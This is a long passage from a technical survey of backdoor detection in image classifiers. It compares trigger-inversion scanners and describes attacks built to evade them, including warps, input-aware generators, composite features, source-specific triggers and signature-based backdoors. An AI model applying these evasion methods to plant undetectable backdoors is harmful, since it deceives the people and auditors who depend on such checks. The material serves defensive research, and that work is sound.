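A defender may not have even one image per label. Liu and colleagues therefore reconstructed images from the network itself and used them to test 23 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. Twenty still scored at least 80%, but the best clean networks had also reached 80% with real images.

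### A compromised neuron in 134th place

The strongest evidence against ABS comes from Shen and colleagues, who compared it with their own method, K-Arm. Four of the six inventors of ABS also worked on K-Arm. In one backdoored network from the first TrojAI round, ABS ranked the compromised neuron 134th. It examined only the top ten, so it never tried to build a trigger for the right neuron.

A longer list of candidates would fix this case but take more time to test. In Liu and colleagues' tests, building triggers for ten candidates took between 80 and 1,100 seconds. Reaching the 134th candidate would take more than 13 times as long, but the first TrojAI round allowed only about 14 minutes per network.

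The problem affected more than one network. After Shen and colleagues removed the networks with filter triggers from the first four training sets, ABS correctly classified 69% of the remaining networks on average. The hidden test sets included all kinds of triggers.

| TrojAI round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, training sets | 67% | 62% | 71% | 79% |
| ROC-AUC, training sets | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
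| ROC-AUC, hidden test sets | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

The rising accuracy is misleading. Removing the filter triggers left more clean networks than backdoored ones in the later rounds, so a scanner could score well by labeling most networks clean. The ROC-AUC isn't affected by this imbalance, and from the second round on it is close to 0.5, the score expected from random guessing.

On ImageNet networks, however, Shen and colleagues found that ABS correctly classified all seven networks with universal backdoors, all six with source-specific ones and all the clean networks tested alongside them. The universal backdoors came from neuron hijacking, which suits ABS particularly well because it builds the backdoor around a chosen neuron. The success on source-specific backdoors is more surprising, though ABS took about 389,000 seconds (four and a half days) per network on that set, compared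 with 4,900 seconds on the universal set.

These results probably differ from Liu and colleagues' for several reasons. The TrojAI networks varied more in architecture and often had source-specific backdoors. Many also had natural features that worked like triggers, which ABS cannot distinguish from planted triggers. The hidden test sets were also a fairer test of ABS's ranking, which had worked well on networks similar to those it was designed on.

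### Do backdoors always have prominent neurons?

Pang and colleagues tested ABS on CIFAR-10 networks with seven kinds of backdoor. The target label's average anomaly index ranged from 2.9 to 15.6 across the attacks, always above the usual threshold of 2. For six of the seven attacks, ABS produced the highest index of the five scanners tested. But it recovered triggers of 16 to 18 pixels, while the planted triggers covered nine. Pang and colleagues suggest that the backdoor may occupy several neurons while ABS uses only the most abnormal one. The recovered size hardly varied between attacks, so a search setting may also be responsible.

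*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger support for the idea of compromised neurons. The researchers knew the triggers, so they could measure how much each neuron responded to them and remove the most responsive ones. For each of the ten attacks they tested this way, there was a cutoff at which removing neurons disabled the backdoor and kept the network accurate on clean images. But they also showed that an attacker who controls training can spread a backdoor across many neurons, so that removing the responsive ones damages normal performance too.

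Even an obvious compromised neuron doesn't help ABS find the trigger if no change to the image activates that neuron. In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026), the attacker activates the backdoor by disturbing the hardware while the network is running. The trigger never appears in the image, so ABS and Neural Cleanse became less reliable or failed.

### Disturbing all the neurons at once

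A more recent scanner avoids having to pick the right neuron. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, add noise to every neuron together. They multiply the weights $w$ by $1+\delta$ and the biases $b$ by $1+\xi$, and choose the noise to make the network as inaccurate as possible on clean images:

$$\max_{\delta,\,\xi}\; \ell\big(y,\, f(x;\,(1+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b)\big).$$

Here $y$ is the correct label. A limit on the size of the noise keeps it from destroying the network. In a clean network, the resulting errors are spread over many labels. In a backdoored one, the noise also excites the neurons that respond to the trigger, so the network misclassifies many inputs as the target label.

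The outcome varied a lot between runs, so BAN adds a second step. It splits the network into a part $g$ that computes the activations before the final layer and the final layer $f_L$, and learns a mask $m$ over those activations by minimizing

$$\ell\big(y, f_L(g(x)\odot m)\big) - \ell\big(y, f_L(g(x)\odot(1-m))\big) + \lambda_1|m|.$$

The mask keeps activations that are enough to recognize the image correctly. The remaining activations, selected by $1-m$, should not help with recognition but may include those the backdoor uses. BAN passes only these remaining activations from the noisy network to the final layer, and flags the network if it then gives a large share of clean images the same wrong label.

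Xu and colleagues tested BAN on 360 CIFAR-10 networks with three architectures. Each row of the table covers 60 networks and shows the share classified correctly.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | BAN |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean network) | 100% | 100% |
| Small patch | 93% | 98% |
| Faint noise over the image | 98% | 92% |
| Slight warp | 57% | 98% |
| Dynamic trigger | 0% | 98% |
| Reduced colour depth | 15% | 97% |

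BAN averaged 97.2%, compared with 86.4% for the best rival, an improved version of BTI-DBF. BAN also made no mistakes on 60 networks trained on TinyImageNet or a 200-class part of ImageNet. It saves time by not searching each label separately, and took about 56 seconds per network on CIFAR-10 and 19 minutes on the ImageNet networks. It also detected a source-specific backdoor with dynamic triggers that was designed to make triggered and clean images look alike inside the network.

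These results don't show whether BAN is better than ABS, which Xu and colleagues left out of their comparison. BAN also needs more data. It used 1% of the training set, which is 500 images for CIFAR-10, while ABS used ten. Its mask depends heavily on $\lambda_1$. In one CIFAR-10 network, the mask kept nearly everything when $\lambda_1$ was 0.7, with a size of 7,898 out of a possible 8,192, but shrank to 597 at 0.8. Xu and colleagues chose 0.75 by checking the mask's size. A defender can do this without knowing whether there is a backdoor, but a different network may need a different value.

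BAN identifies the target label but doesn't produce a trigger that a defender could inspect or stamp on an image. It can still help with repair, because the defender can retrain the network to give correct answers despite the noise. On five CIFAR-10 networks, this lowered the average attack success rate from 99.3% to 2.2%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 93.8% to 92.4%.

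## Which triggers does a search for a small patch miss?

Searching for one unusually small change succeeds if the attacker uses a single small trigger that works on every image. The search can miss triggers that are too large to look unusual, that have to change with the image, or that work only on images from one class.

### Large triggers

A large trigger can still stand out, but only if clean labels need much larger changes. Wang and colleagues tested this on GTSRB by enlarging their white square from 4×4 pixels (1.6% of the image) to 16×16 (25%). The recovered triggers grew with the planted ones. Once the square was larger than 14×14, the target label's trigger was as large as those of clean labels, and the anomaly index fell below 2.

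The table compares the limits for three of their datasets with the one that Liu and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Labels | Largest trigger that Neural Cleanse detected | Approximate pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 18% of the image | 140 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 19% | 196 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 39% | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 4% every time, 6% in 40% of cases | 41 to 61 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the differences in these limits to the number of labels. A trigger for a clean label has to outweigh the features of every other class, so clean triggers tend to be larger when there are more classes, and a larger planted trigger is still small enough by comparison to stand out. The number of labels can't be the whole explanation, because GTSRB has four times as many labels as MNIST but almost the same limit, while CIFAR-10 has as many labels as MNIST but a much lower limit.

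The kind of image probably matters too, because photographs of animals and vehicles contain compact features, such as antlers and wings, that can produce a clean label with relatively few pixels. A planted patch of 61 pixels may not be much smaller than a wing, so the search is less likely to settle on it and the outlier test has a smaller gap to detect. Liu and colleagues also used VGG19, a deeper network than the ones Wang and colleagues trained on MNIST and GTSRB. The limit also depends on the number of clean images, because the triggers found for clean labels shrink when they have to work on only a few images.

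Two planted triggers with the same area can differ greatly in how easy they are to detect, because a network may respond to only part of a trigger. In the Trojan Square network, for example, the recovered trigger was less than a tenth of the size of the planted one. Liu and colleagues write that Wang and colleagues had also found Neural Cleanse less effective for trigger sizes above 6%, but the limits in Wang and colleagues' paper are all much higher.

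Attackers don't necessarily need small triggers. Liu and colleagues point out that nobody sees the trigger until the attack, and by then it may not matter if people notice it.

A trigger can also be large but hard to notice. In a blended attack, the attacker mixes a faint picture into the whole image. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023) describes one that blends a Hello Kitty picture into 224×224 images at a ratio of 0.1. A mask and pattern can represent this trigger exactly if every mask value is 0.1, but its size is then about 5,018, almost nine times that of the white square in the PubFig network.

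A search for a small patch may still find a trigger that covers the whole image, because a small part of the trigger may be enough to activate the backdoor. In Xu and colleagues' tests of BAN, Neural Cleanse detected almost every network whose trigger was faint noise over the whole image.

### Colour filters

Other triggers don't fit the mask-and-pattern formula, $(1-m)x + m\Delta$. The formula uses the same $m$ and $\Delta$ for every image, so a pixel's new red value depends only on its old red value. And because $m$ is between 0 and 1, the formula can shrink the difference between two images at that pixel but can't increase it.

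The Nashville filter increases contrast, which this formula can't do. The Gotham filter turns images almost black and white, so each pixel's new red value also depends on its old green and blue values. A search could try to imitate Nashville's yellowish colour with a faint tint, but a 30% tint over a 32×32 image already has a size of 307.

When the trigger doesn't fit the formula, the search still returns the smallest mask and pattern it can find. This may be an ordinary feature of the target class, about as large as the triggers found for labels without a backdoor, or a smaller patch that happens to activate the same neurons as the real trigger. Which one the search finds, and so whether it detects the backdoor, depends on what the network has learned.

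In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) compared existing scanners with their own method on CIFAR-10. For three of the existing scanners, the table shows how many of 20 backdoored networks each detected for each kind of trigger.

| Scanner | Patch | Colour filter | Slight warp | Input-aware trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 18 | 13 | 11 | 3 |
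| DeepInspect | 20 | 6 | 11 | 4 |
| K-Arm | 20 | 0 | 9 | 2 |

K-Arm found every patch trigger but no filter triggers. ABS did best on filter triggers, probably because it has a separate search for them. On 20 clean networks, ABS and K-Arm raised no false alarms, and DeepInspect raised two.

### Warps

A warp moves pixels slightly instead of changing their colours. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) lays a 4×4 grid of points over the image, shifts each point by a small random amount, and interpolates between the points to get a smooth distortion. It uses the same distortion for every image, but the effect on a pixel depends on the neighbouring pixels. The same shift might brighten a pixel in one image and darken it in another, so no fixed pattern can reproduce the trigger.

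The change is hard to see. Forty people who had learned how the attack works judged whether traffic-sign images were genuine, and they were wrong 28% of the time, compared with at most 7.7% for the earlier attacks in the same test.

Nguyen and Tran's first networks responded reliably to the warp, but Neural Cleanse detected them. Its search returned a few scattered points, a much smaller pattern than it finds for a clean network. The networks had apparently learned pixel-level artefacts of the warping instead of the warp itself, and a small fixed pattern could imitate those artefacts.

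Nguyen and Tran therefore changed the training. They warped and relabelled 10% of the images as before, but distorted another 20% with a randomly altered warp and kept their correct labels. The network had to recognize the particular warp, because artefacts common to all warped images no longer predicted the target label. The attack succeeded 99.55% of the time on CIFAR-10. The pattern that Neural Cleanse recovered for "airplane" now resembled the airplane-like shape it finds in a clean network. The anomaly index stayed below 2 on all four datasets, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 it was lower than for the clean networks.

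Other researchers found such networks easier to detect. In the table above, the three scanners caught about half of them, and Neural Cleanse did about as well in Xu and colleagues' tests. The special training evidently doesn't always remove every feature that a small patch can imitate.

### Triggers computed from each image

A search for a small patch can still find a trigger that varies. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes triggers with varying patterns and positions. If each pattern works on any image, a defender can search as usual and only has to find one pattern in one position.

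The search has a harder time when each image needs its own trigger. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, train a generator $g$ that computes a pattern from the image, together with the classifier that responds to it. The training loss includes the term

$$\frac{\lVert x - x'\rVert}{\lVert g(x) - g(x')\rVert},$$

which is large if two different images $x$ and $x'$ receive similar patterns. It therefore discourages the generator from producing one pattern for all images.

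A classifier trained with a different pattern for each image might still respond to any of those patterns on any image. To prevent this, Nguyen and Tran stamp a tenth of the training examples with a pattern computed for another image and keep the correct label, so the classifier learns to ignore patterns made for other images. On CIFAR-10, an image's own pattern produced the target label 99.32% of the time. When images carried a pattern made for another image, the classifier still labelled 88.16% of them correctly on CIFAR-10 and 96.80% on GTSRB.

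This training defeats the search Neural Cleanse runs for one pattern that works on 99% of images. The classifier has learned that a pattern made for one image should have no effect on another, so the best fixed pattern is likely to be a natural feature of the target class. Nguyen and Tran report an anomaly index below 2 on all three of their datasets. Independent results agree better here than for warps. Neural Cleanse missed every dynamic trigger in Xu and colleagues' tests, and the scanners in the table above found at most four out of 20.

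*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) uses steganography to hide a short string in each image. An encoder network adds the string as faint noise that depends on the image. The classifier learns to give the target label to images that contain the string. No single noise pattern hides the string in every image, so a mask and pattern can't represent the trigger. A search could still succeed if the classifier relied on some artefact that all the encoded images share, as Nguyen and Tran's first warped networks did.

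### Combinations of ordinary objects

A trigger can also be a combination of ordinary features. Lin, Xu and colleagues train networks to output the target label when an image combines features learned from clean classes (*Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features*, 2020). For example, a network might label pictures of dogs and pictures of cars correctly but label a picture with both as "airplane".

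To reproduce this trigger on arbitrary images, a fixed patch would have to contain a recognizable dog and a recognizable car. Such a patch would probably be at least as large as the natural patterns that lead to clean labels, so its size wouldn't make "airplane" stand out. Many different dogs and cars would also work, so the trigger isn't a fixed pattern. Lin and colleagues, a team of four that included two of the inventors of ABS, tested the attack on seven tasks with two scanners, and neither scanner detected any of the backdoors.

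In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran Neural Cleanse on networks with ten kinds of trigger, including patches, blended pictures, warps and sample-specific noise. It detected 53% of the backdoored networks on CIFAR-10 and 54% on GTSRB, but all of them on MNIST, where every trigger was a patch. On CIFAR-10, it also wrongly flagged 18% of clean networks, even though the researchers had tuned the threshold separately for each combination of dataset and architecture.

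### Several triggers for one label

An attacker can also plant several small, fixed triggers for the same label. The search is then likely to find one and miss the rest, because adding a second trigger makes the mask larger but not much more effective. Finding one small trigger is enough to flag the label, so the missed triggers are mainly a problem for repair.

Wang and colleagues planted nine white 4×4 squares as triggers in a network trained on GTSRB, all for the same target label. The squares were in the four corners, at the middle of the four edges and in the centre, and each worked more than 90% of the time. One run of Neural Cleanse found only one of them. After three rounds of searching for a trigger and retraining the network to ignore it, each of the nine worked less than 5% of the time. The retraining must therefore have weakened triggers that the searches hadn't found, probably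 because the squares looked identical. Nine triggers with different shapes and colours might take more rounds.

### Triggers that work on one class

A source-specific backdoor works only on images from certain classes. Its trigger can be as small as the white square and, as *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) notes, is the same for all triggered images. Neural Cleanse misses this trigger because it pools images of all classes and requires a trigger to work on 99% of them.

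Suppose the 16-pixel patch from the earlier invented example makes the network label cats as "airplane" but has no effect on other classes. In a network with ten equally common classes, it works on a ninth of the images that aren't already airplanes. Its average cross-entropy on those images is then

$$\frac{1 \times 0.02 + 8 \times 3.91}{9} \approx 3.48,$$

and the size penalty raises its total loss to 3.64. The wing pattern, which works on every class, has a total loss of 0.91. The search has every reason to return the wing, although the planted patch is less than a fifth of its size.

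In an all-to-all backdoor, a single trigger shifts every class to the next one, so the model classifies cats as deer and deer as dogs. The trigger changes the label of nearly every image, but for any one target label it works only on a single source class, so a pooled search misses it too.

The remedy is to search each pair of source and target labels separately, as Xiang and colleagues do. Wang and colleagues also detected the one source-specific backdoor in an MNIST network this way, but searching every pair takes a lot of computation when there are many labels.

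### Triggers that need a secret key

Cryptography sets a theoretical limit on this kind of search. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes a backdoor based on digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The backdoored classifier checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. Each image needs its own signature, so there is no common change to find. An almost correct signature is invalid, so the gradient can't guide the search towards a correct one. Even a defender who has seen triggered images can't make new ones. The proof that the backdoor is undetectable only covers defenders who query the classifier without examining its weights. Someone who examines them might notice the signature check, and the paper leaves open whether ordinary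 training could produce a backdoor that needs a secret key and also can't be found by inspecting the weights.

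## How can a trigger be recovered when it is not a fixed patch?

To find a warp or a colour filter, a defender can search for a function $F$ instead of a mask and pattern. $F$ takes a whole image and returns an altered version, so the change can depend on the image. ABS does this for filters, using a transformation with only a few adjustable weights. Later methods make $F$ a U-Net, a neural network that outputs an image the same size as its input, and train it by gradient descent.

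A U-Net is flexible enough that it could learn to add a different adversarial change to every image, or to paint a faint airplane into it, and so make even a clean network predict almost any label. The size of the change can't distinguish these false triggers from real ones, because real warps and filters also alter nearly every pixel. The three main methods of this kind, FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF, therefore also constrain how the change affects activations inside the classifier.

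### FeatureRE

Wang and colleagues introduced FeatureRE in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*. They split the classifier into a part $A$, which computes the activations of the last convolutional layer, and a part $B$, which turns those activations into a label. Because a universal trigger works whatever else is in the image, they infer that the activations representing the trigger don't depend on those representing the image's content.

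Let $m$ be a mask over the activations $a = A(x)$, and let $t$ be a list of activation values. Triggered images should then all lie on

$$H = \{a : m\odot a = m\odot t\}.$$

The masked neurons have the same values for every triggered image, while the other neurons can have any values. $H$, which Wang and colleagues call a hyperplane, is strictly one only if the mask selects a single neuron, because each additional neuron adds an equation and removes a dimension.

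They checked this on CIFAR-10 networks with six kinds of backdoor. They used the known triggers to find the 3% of neurons that mattered most to each backdoor, then measured the combined strength of those neurons' activations. The combined strength was about the same for most triggered images, so plotting it against the main directions of variation among clean images gave a flat sheet for the triggered images but not for the clean ones. This supports the idea but doesn't fully confirm it, because two images can have the same combined strength with different neurons active.

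A defender doesn't know the trigger, so FeatureRE searches for the transformation and the mask together:

$$\min_{F,\,m}\; \ell\big(y_t,\, B((1-m)\odot A(x) + m\odot t)\big), \qquad t = \operatorname{mean}_x\big(m\odot A(F(x))\big).$$

It applies $F$ to the clean images, averages the masked activations, and transplants the average into the activations of an unaltered image. The loss is low if $B$ then gives the target label. The search also has to respect three limits:

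- The mean squared difference between $F(x)$ and $x$ is at most 0.15, so that the altered image still resembles the original.
- The standard deviation of the masked activations across altered images is at most 0.25, which keeps these images close to $H$.
- The mask covers at most 5% of the activations. Without this limit, the search could transplant the network's whole representation of an airplane.

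FeatureRE alternates between updating $F$ and updating $m$, and adds a penalty whenever a limit is exceeded. It flags a label if the transplanted activations produce that label on more than 80% of images. The published algorithm doesn't check whether the altered images $F(x)$ themselves fool the classifier.

### An example with three neurons

Suppose the last convolutional layer has three neurons, which respond to wings ($a_1$), fur ($a_2$) and a particular warp ($a_3$). The logit for "airplane" is $a_1 + 3a_3$, and the logit for "cat" is $a_2$. The table shows invented activations for two cat pictures, each in three versions: clean, with the warp, and with an adversarial change made separately for that picture.

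| | Clean | Warped | Adversarial change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cat | (1, 6, 0) | (1, 5.8, 4.1) | (7, 6, 0) |
| Second cat | (0, 4, 0) | (0, 4.2, 3.9) | (4.5, 4, 0) |

Each change makes the network label both cats "airplane". For the warp, the mask $(0,0,1)$ selects the third neuron. Its average activation is 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the images lie close to the plane $a_3 = 4$. Replacing the first clean cat's third activation with this average gives $(1, 6, 4)$, with logits of 13 for "airplane" and 6 for "cat".

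The adversarial changes work through the first neuron, so the mask would have to be $(1,0,0)$. The standard deviation is now 1.25, far above the limit. The average, 5.75, also fails when transplanted into the first cat, whose "cat" logit is 6.

However, a change that added the same wing to every picture might raise the first neuron to 7 each time. The standard deviation would then be zero, and the transplant would work on both cats. The constraint on activations rules out changes that depend on quirks of individual images, but it doesn't distinguish a planted trigger from an ordinary feature that works on all of them. Only the limits on the size of the change and of the mask could exclude such a feature.

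### How well FeatureRE detects backdoors

Wang and colleagues tested FeatureRE on the same CIFAR-10 networks as ABS, DeepInspect and K-Arm, with ten clean images per class. It detected all 20 networks with patch triggers, 18 of 20 with colour filters, 18 of 20 with warps and 19 of 20 with input-aware triggers, and wrongly flagged one of 20 clean networks. With warps on MNIST and GTSRB included, FeatureRE's average accuracy was 93%, 17 to 35 percentage points above ABS, DeepInspect, K-Arm and TABOR.

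In smaller tests on other attacks, FeatureRE detected nine of ten all-to-all backdoors, which it can search for because it goes through pairs of source and target labels. It also detected all ten backdoors triggered by a faint wave pattern, eight of ten from an attack that poisons images without changing their labels, and four of five with sample-specific triggers on 200 classes of ImageNet. Accuracy stayed at 90% or more when any one of the three limits varied within a fairly wide range, but it fell considerably with fewer than ten images per class.

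### UNICORN

FeatureRE lets the U-Net change the image in any way that respects the limits. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, a paper by largely the same team, instead keep the mask and pattern but apply them to a different representation of the image. With $\phi$ as an invertible function that converts pixels into this representation, the triggered image is

$$x' = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x) + m\odot\Delta\big).$$

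If $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. Other choices of $\phi$ can turn a varying trigger into a fixed one. Suppose the trigger reduces colour depth by rounding every colour value down to a multiple of 8. It changes 173 to 168 but 42 to 40, so no fixed change to the pixels reproduces it. If $\phi$ converts the values to binary, the trigger changes 10101101 to 10101000 and 00101010 to 00101000. A mask that selects the last three digits and a pattern that sets them to zero then describe the trigger exactly.

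The defender doesn't know which representation the attacker used, so UNICORN learns one. It uses two U-Nets, $P$ and $Q$, in place of $\phi$ and its inverse, and trains them together with the mask and pattern. By default, $Q(P(x))$ must reproduce the image to within 0.01, the mask may cover at most 10% of the new representation, and the structural similarity (SSIM) between the altered and original images must be above 0.85.

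These requirements still allow changes that have nothing to do with a backdoor. UNICORN therefore also learns a mask $m'$ over the classifier's inner activations and requires

$$\ell\big(y_t,\, B(m'\odot A(F(x)) + (1-m')\odot A(x'))\big) < 0.5,$$

where $F(x)$ is the image with the recovered trigger and, here, $x'$ is a different clean image. A loss of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the target label. This disentanglement constraint resembles FeatureRE's transplant, but it uses the activations of each altered image instead of an average. The mask $m'$ selects about 10% of the activations.

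The tests covered nine architectures and eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The triggers UNICORN recovered worked on 95.60% of new images on average. The table compares UNICORN with Neural Cleanse on a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10.

| Planted trigger | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.4% | 99.6% |
| Three Instagram filters | 64–74% | 95–98% |
| Warp | 61.9% | 99.95% |
| Reduced colour depth | 55.8% | 99.3% |

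The disentanglement constraint accounted for much of this. Removing it on another architecture, EfficientNetB0, lowered the average success rate from 94.25% to 64.56%. UNICORN also worked on an encoder, a network that outputs activations instead of labels and on which other classifiers are built. For the encoder, the search made altered images resemble one reference image of the target class, and the recovered triggers worked 97% of the time in classifiers built on it.

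The 95.60% is an attack success rate measured on networks known to have backdoors, though Reese and colleagues present it as evidence that UNICORN is a robust defence. A flexible transformation may work nearly as well on a clean network, which would explain why UNICORN wrongly flagged about half of the clean runs in Yang and colleagues' tests.

### BTI-DBF

FeatureRE and UNICORN both start by guessing a target label and looking for activations that lead to it. BTI-DBF, introduced in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), instead starts by identifying the activations the network needs for clean images, since a defender has clean images but no triggered ones. It treats the rest as suspicious. To separate the two groups, it learns a mask $m$ over the activations by minimizing the classification loss from the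 selected activations minus the loss from the remaining ones. BAN later uses the same objective with an added penalty on the size of the mask.

The second step trains a U-Net $G$ to alter images so that the benign activations stay the same and the others change as much as possible:

$$\min_G\; \big\|(A(x)-A(G(x)))\odot m\big\| - \big\|(A(x)-A(G(x)))\odot(1-m)\big\|,$$

subject to $\|x-G(x)\|\le\tau$. Neither step needs a target label. The defender looks at the altered images afterwards and takes the label that the classifier gives them most often. One search therefore replaces a separate search for every label. On CIFAR-10 it took about 60 seconds, less than a twentieth of UNICORN's time and less than a third of the time of the mask-free search.

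Xu and colleagues tested whether each method identified the correct target label. They used ten backdoored networks per attack and ran each method five times on each network. The defender had 5% of the training images, or 2,500 for CIFAR-10. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
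| Faint noise over the image | 100% | 92% | 96% | 100% |
| Slight warp | 16% | 18% | 86% | 100% |
| Input-aware trigger | 18% | 22% | 18% | 100% |
| Reduced colour depth | 16% | 16% | 34% | 98% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, so FeatureRE did little better than chance on the three kinds of trigger its feature-space search was designed to find. BTI-DBF also identified the right label at least 94% of the time in every test on GTSRB and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. On those datasets, FeatureRE and UNICORN stayed below 50% for all three kinds of trigger. Without its first step, BTI-DBF's rate on CIFAR-10 fell to between 22% and 68%.

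These figures are hard to reconcile with FeatureRE's earlier detection of 18 out of 20 warps and 19 out of 20 input-aware triggers. The gap may be partly due to the tests' different definitions of detection. Wang and colleagues counted a backdoored network as detected if the scanner flagged it, even if the transformation it found led to the wrong label. Xu and colleagues required the right label but included no clean networks, so their test did not measure false alarms.

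### Can benign and backdoor features be separated?

All three methods assume that a mask can separate the activations that represent the trigger from those that represent the image's ordinary content. The FeatureRE paper argues that this separation is nearly unavoidable in a successful backdoor, because a network that mixed the two kinds of features would misclassify some clean images or fail to respond to some triggered ones.

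They tested the argument with an attack that penalizes separation during training. FeatureRE's detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%, where guessing would give 50% if half the networks were backdoored. But the penalty also lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.3% to 87.4% and the attack success rate from nearly 100% to 93.7%. A buyer might notice that a CIFAR-10 network was seven points less accurate than expected.

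Other attacks on separation reduce clean accuracy less. One divides a faint trigger picture into 16 pieces, uses only half of them in each poisoned training image, and gives some images with the trigger their correct labels. In Xu and colleagues' experiments with BTI-DBF, a network trained this way was 94.7% accurate on clean images, compared with 92.8% for their network with an ordinary patch backdoor, but its trigger worked only 81% of the time. They also designed an attack on BTI-DBF by training a network so that its backdoor features could also be used to recognize clean images. This network was 92.5% accurate on clean images, and its trigger worked 99.98% of the time.

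Repairs based on BTI-DBF still brought both attacks' success rates to about 5% or less. For these networks, Xu and colleagues report only the repair results, not how often BTI-DBF identified the correct target label. They acknowledge that their method relies to some extent on separation.

The success of these methods also depends on which layer the defender examines. BTI-DBF identified the target label of input-aware triggers in every run at the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18, but in only 16% of runs two layers earlier and 8% four layers earlier. For patches, the rate was at least 94% at every layer tested. FeatureRE depended less on the layer, with its average accuracy rising from 86.5% at the ninth layer to 94.75% at the last. To defeat these methods, an attacker may therefore need to blur the features only near the end of the network.

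### Trouble with simple patches

The assumption can also fail when nobody has tried to break it. Xu and colleagues, who developed BAN, found that the original BTI-DBF flagged only 5 of 20 ResNet18 networks with patch triggers and none of 20 with faint noise triggers, though it flagged 19 of 20 with input-aware triggers.

They traced this to the objective for the mask. If the mask selects every activation, the first loss is close to zero and no activations are left for the second. With no information, a ten-label classifier gives each label a probability of roughly 10%, so the cross-entropy is $\log 10$, or about 2.3. The search can therefore get a good score by selecting every activation, without finding any backdoor features.

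In a patch-backdoored network, the mask reached a size of 8,054 out of a possible 8,192, and the remaining activations had a loss of 2.17. Adding a size penalty reduced the mask to 2,259, but the network could recognize clean images almost equally well from either part of the activations, with losses of 0.21 and 0.26. Neither mask had isolated the backdoor. In a network triggered by reduced colour depth, by contrast, the remaining activations had a loss of 2.8, which is worse than guessing and suggests that they favoured a wrong label.

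The size penalty still helped with detection. The improved BTI-DBF flagged 18 of the 20 patch networks and all 20 faint-noise networks. The next table shows the detection accuracy of the improved BTI-DBF, FeatureRE and UNICORN on the 360 CIFAR-10 networks that Xu and colleagues used to test BAN, with 60 networks per row.

| Trigger | FeatureRE | UNICORN | Improved BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean network) | 83% | 67% | 85% |
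| Small patch | 77% | 82% | 88% |
| Faint noise over the image | 80% | 92% | 92% |
| Slight warp | 78% | 92% | 80% |
| Input-aware trigger | 62% | 73% | 90% |
| Reduced colour depth | 55% | 67% | 83% |
| Average | 72.5% | 78.6% | 86.4% |

Neural Cleanse averaged only 60.6% on these networks, but it raised no false alarms and beat all three newer methods on simple triggers (patches and faint noise). The newer methods did better on complex triggers. Xu and colleagues suspect that constraints designed to capture strong backdoor features miss weak ones, such as those of a small patch. A defender could run Neural Cleanse alongside UNICORN, but UNICORN would still falsely flag a third of the clean networks.

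The speed of these methods also varies a lot between networks. FeatureRE took about five minutes on a ResNet18 but 100 minutes on a DenseNet121, both trained on CIFAR-10. BTI-DBF took 77 seconds on the CIFAR-10 ResNet18 and 97 minutes on a ResNet18 trained on 200 ImageNet classes.

Xu and colleagues report that the other methods also had difficulty with the source-specific backdoor that BAN detected, because images with its trigger produce activations close to those of clean images.

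### Triggers among the image's own features

An attacker can also put the trigger on top of the features the network uses to recognize the image. In *Isolate Trigger*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied two such attacks on PubFig, one that places a coloured square over the face and one that uses a smile as the trigger. They found that Neural Cleanse tended to reconstruct the target person's facial features instead of the trigger. They think this happens because a network learns faces over many rounds of training and a trigger over only a few, so faces have more influence on the gradient.

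To avoid the target person's features, their method trains a generator to produce a change $G$ that makes the image look more like its own class to the network, and then applies $-G$. This pushes the image away from its class without pulling it towards any other. In a backdoored network, images of a source class should switch to the target label unusually quickly and often. The method counts these switches for every pair of labels and uses a clustering algorithm to pick out suspicious pairs. Because it doesn't search each label separately, it took about half a second per image on PubFig, compared with 250 seconds for Neural Cleanse.

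A second stage locates the trigger more precisely. It makes slightly altered versions $x_i$ of an image and compares the suspect network $f$ with a clean reference network $f_s$:

$$E_i = \|f(x)-f(x_i)\|_2 - \|f_s(x)-f_s(x_i)\|_2.$$

Both networks respond to changes in the face, so the subtraction should remove much of that response. Sun and colleagues expect the largest remaining values to come from facial features, the smallest from noise, and those in between from the trigger. They use only the middle values as a mask for the search. This takes 541 seconds per image on PubFig, so they apply it only to classes flagged in the first stage.

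Sun and colleagues train the reference network on the defender's own clean images, which seriously limits when the method is useful. A defender with enough images to train an accurate network has little need for the suspect one. If there are too few images, the two networks may respond to faces differently, which would make the subtraction less reliable.

The table shows the share of poisoned classes that each method identified. One of the tests used faint stripes across traffic signs. GangSweep is an earlier method that generates triggers with a neural network, and MESA is Qiao and colleagues' generator method.

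| Method | Square over the face | Smile | Stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 95% | 72% | 10% |
| GangSweep | 56% | 62% | 81% |
| MESA | 50% | 60% | 19% |
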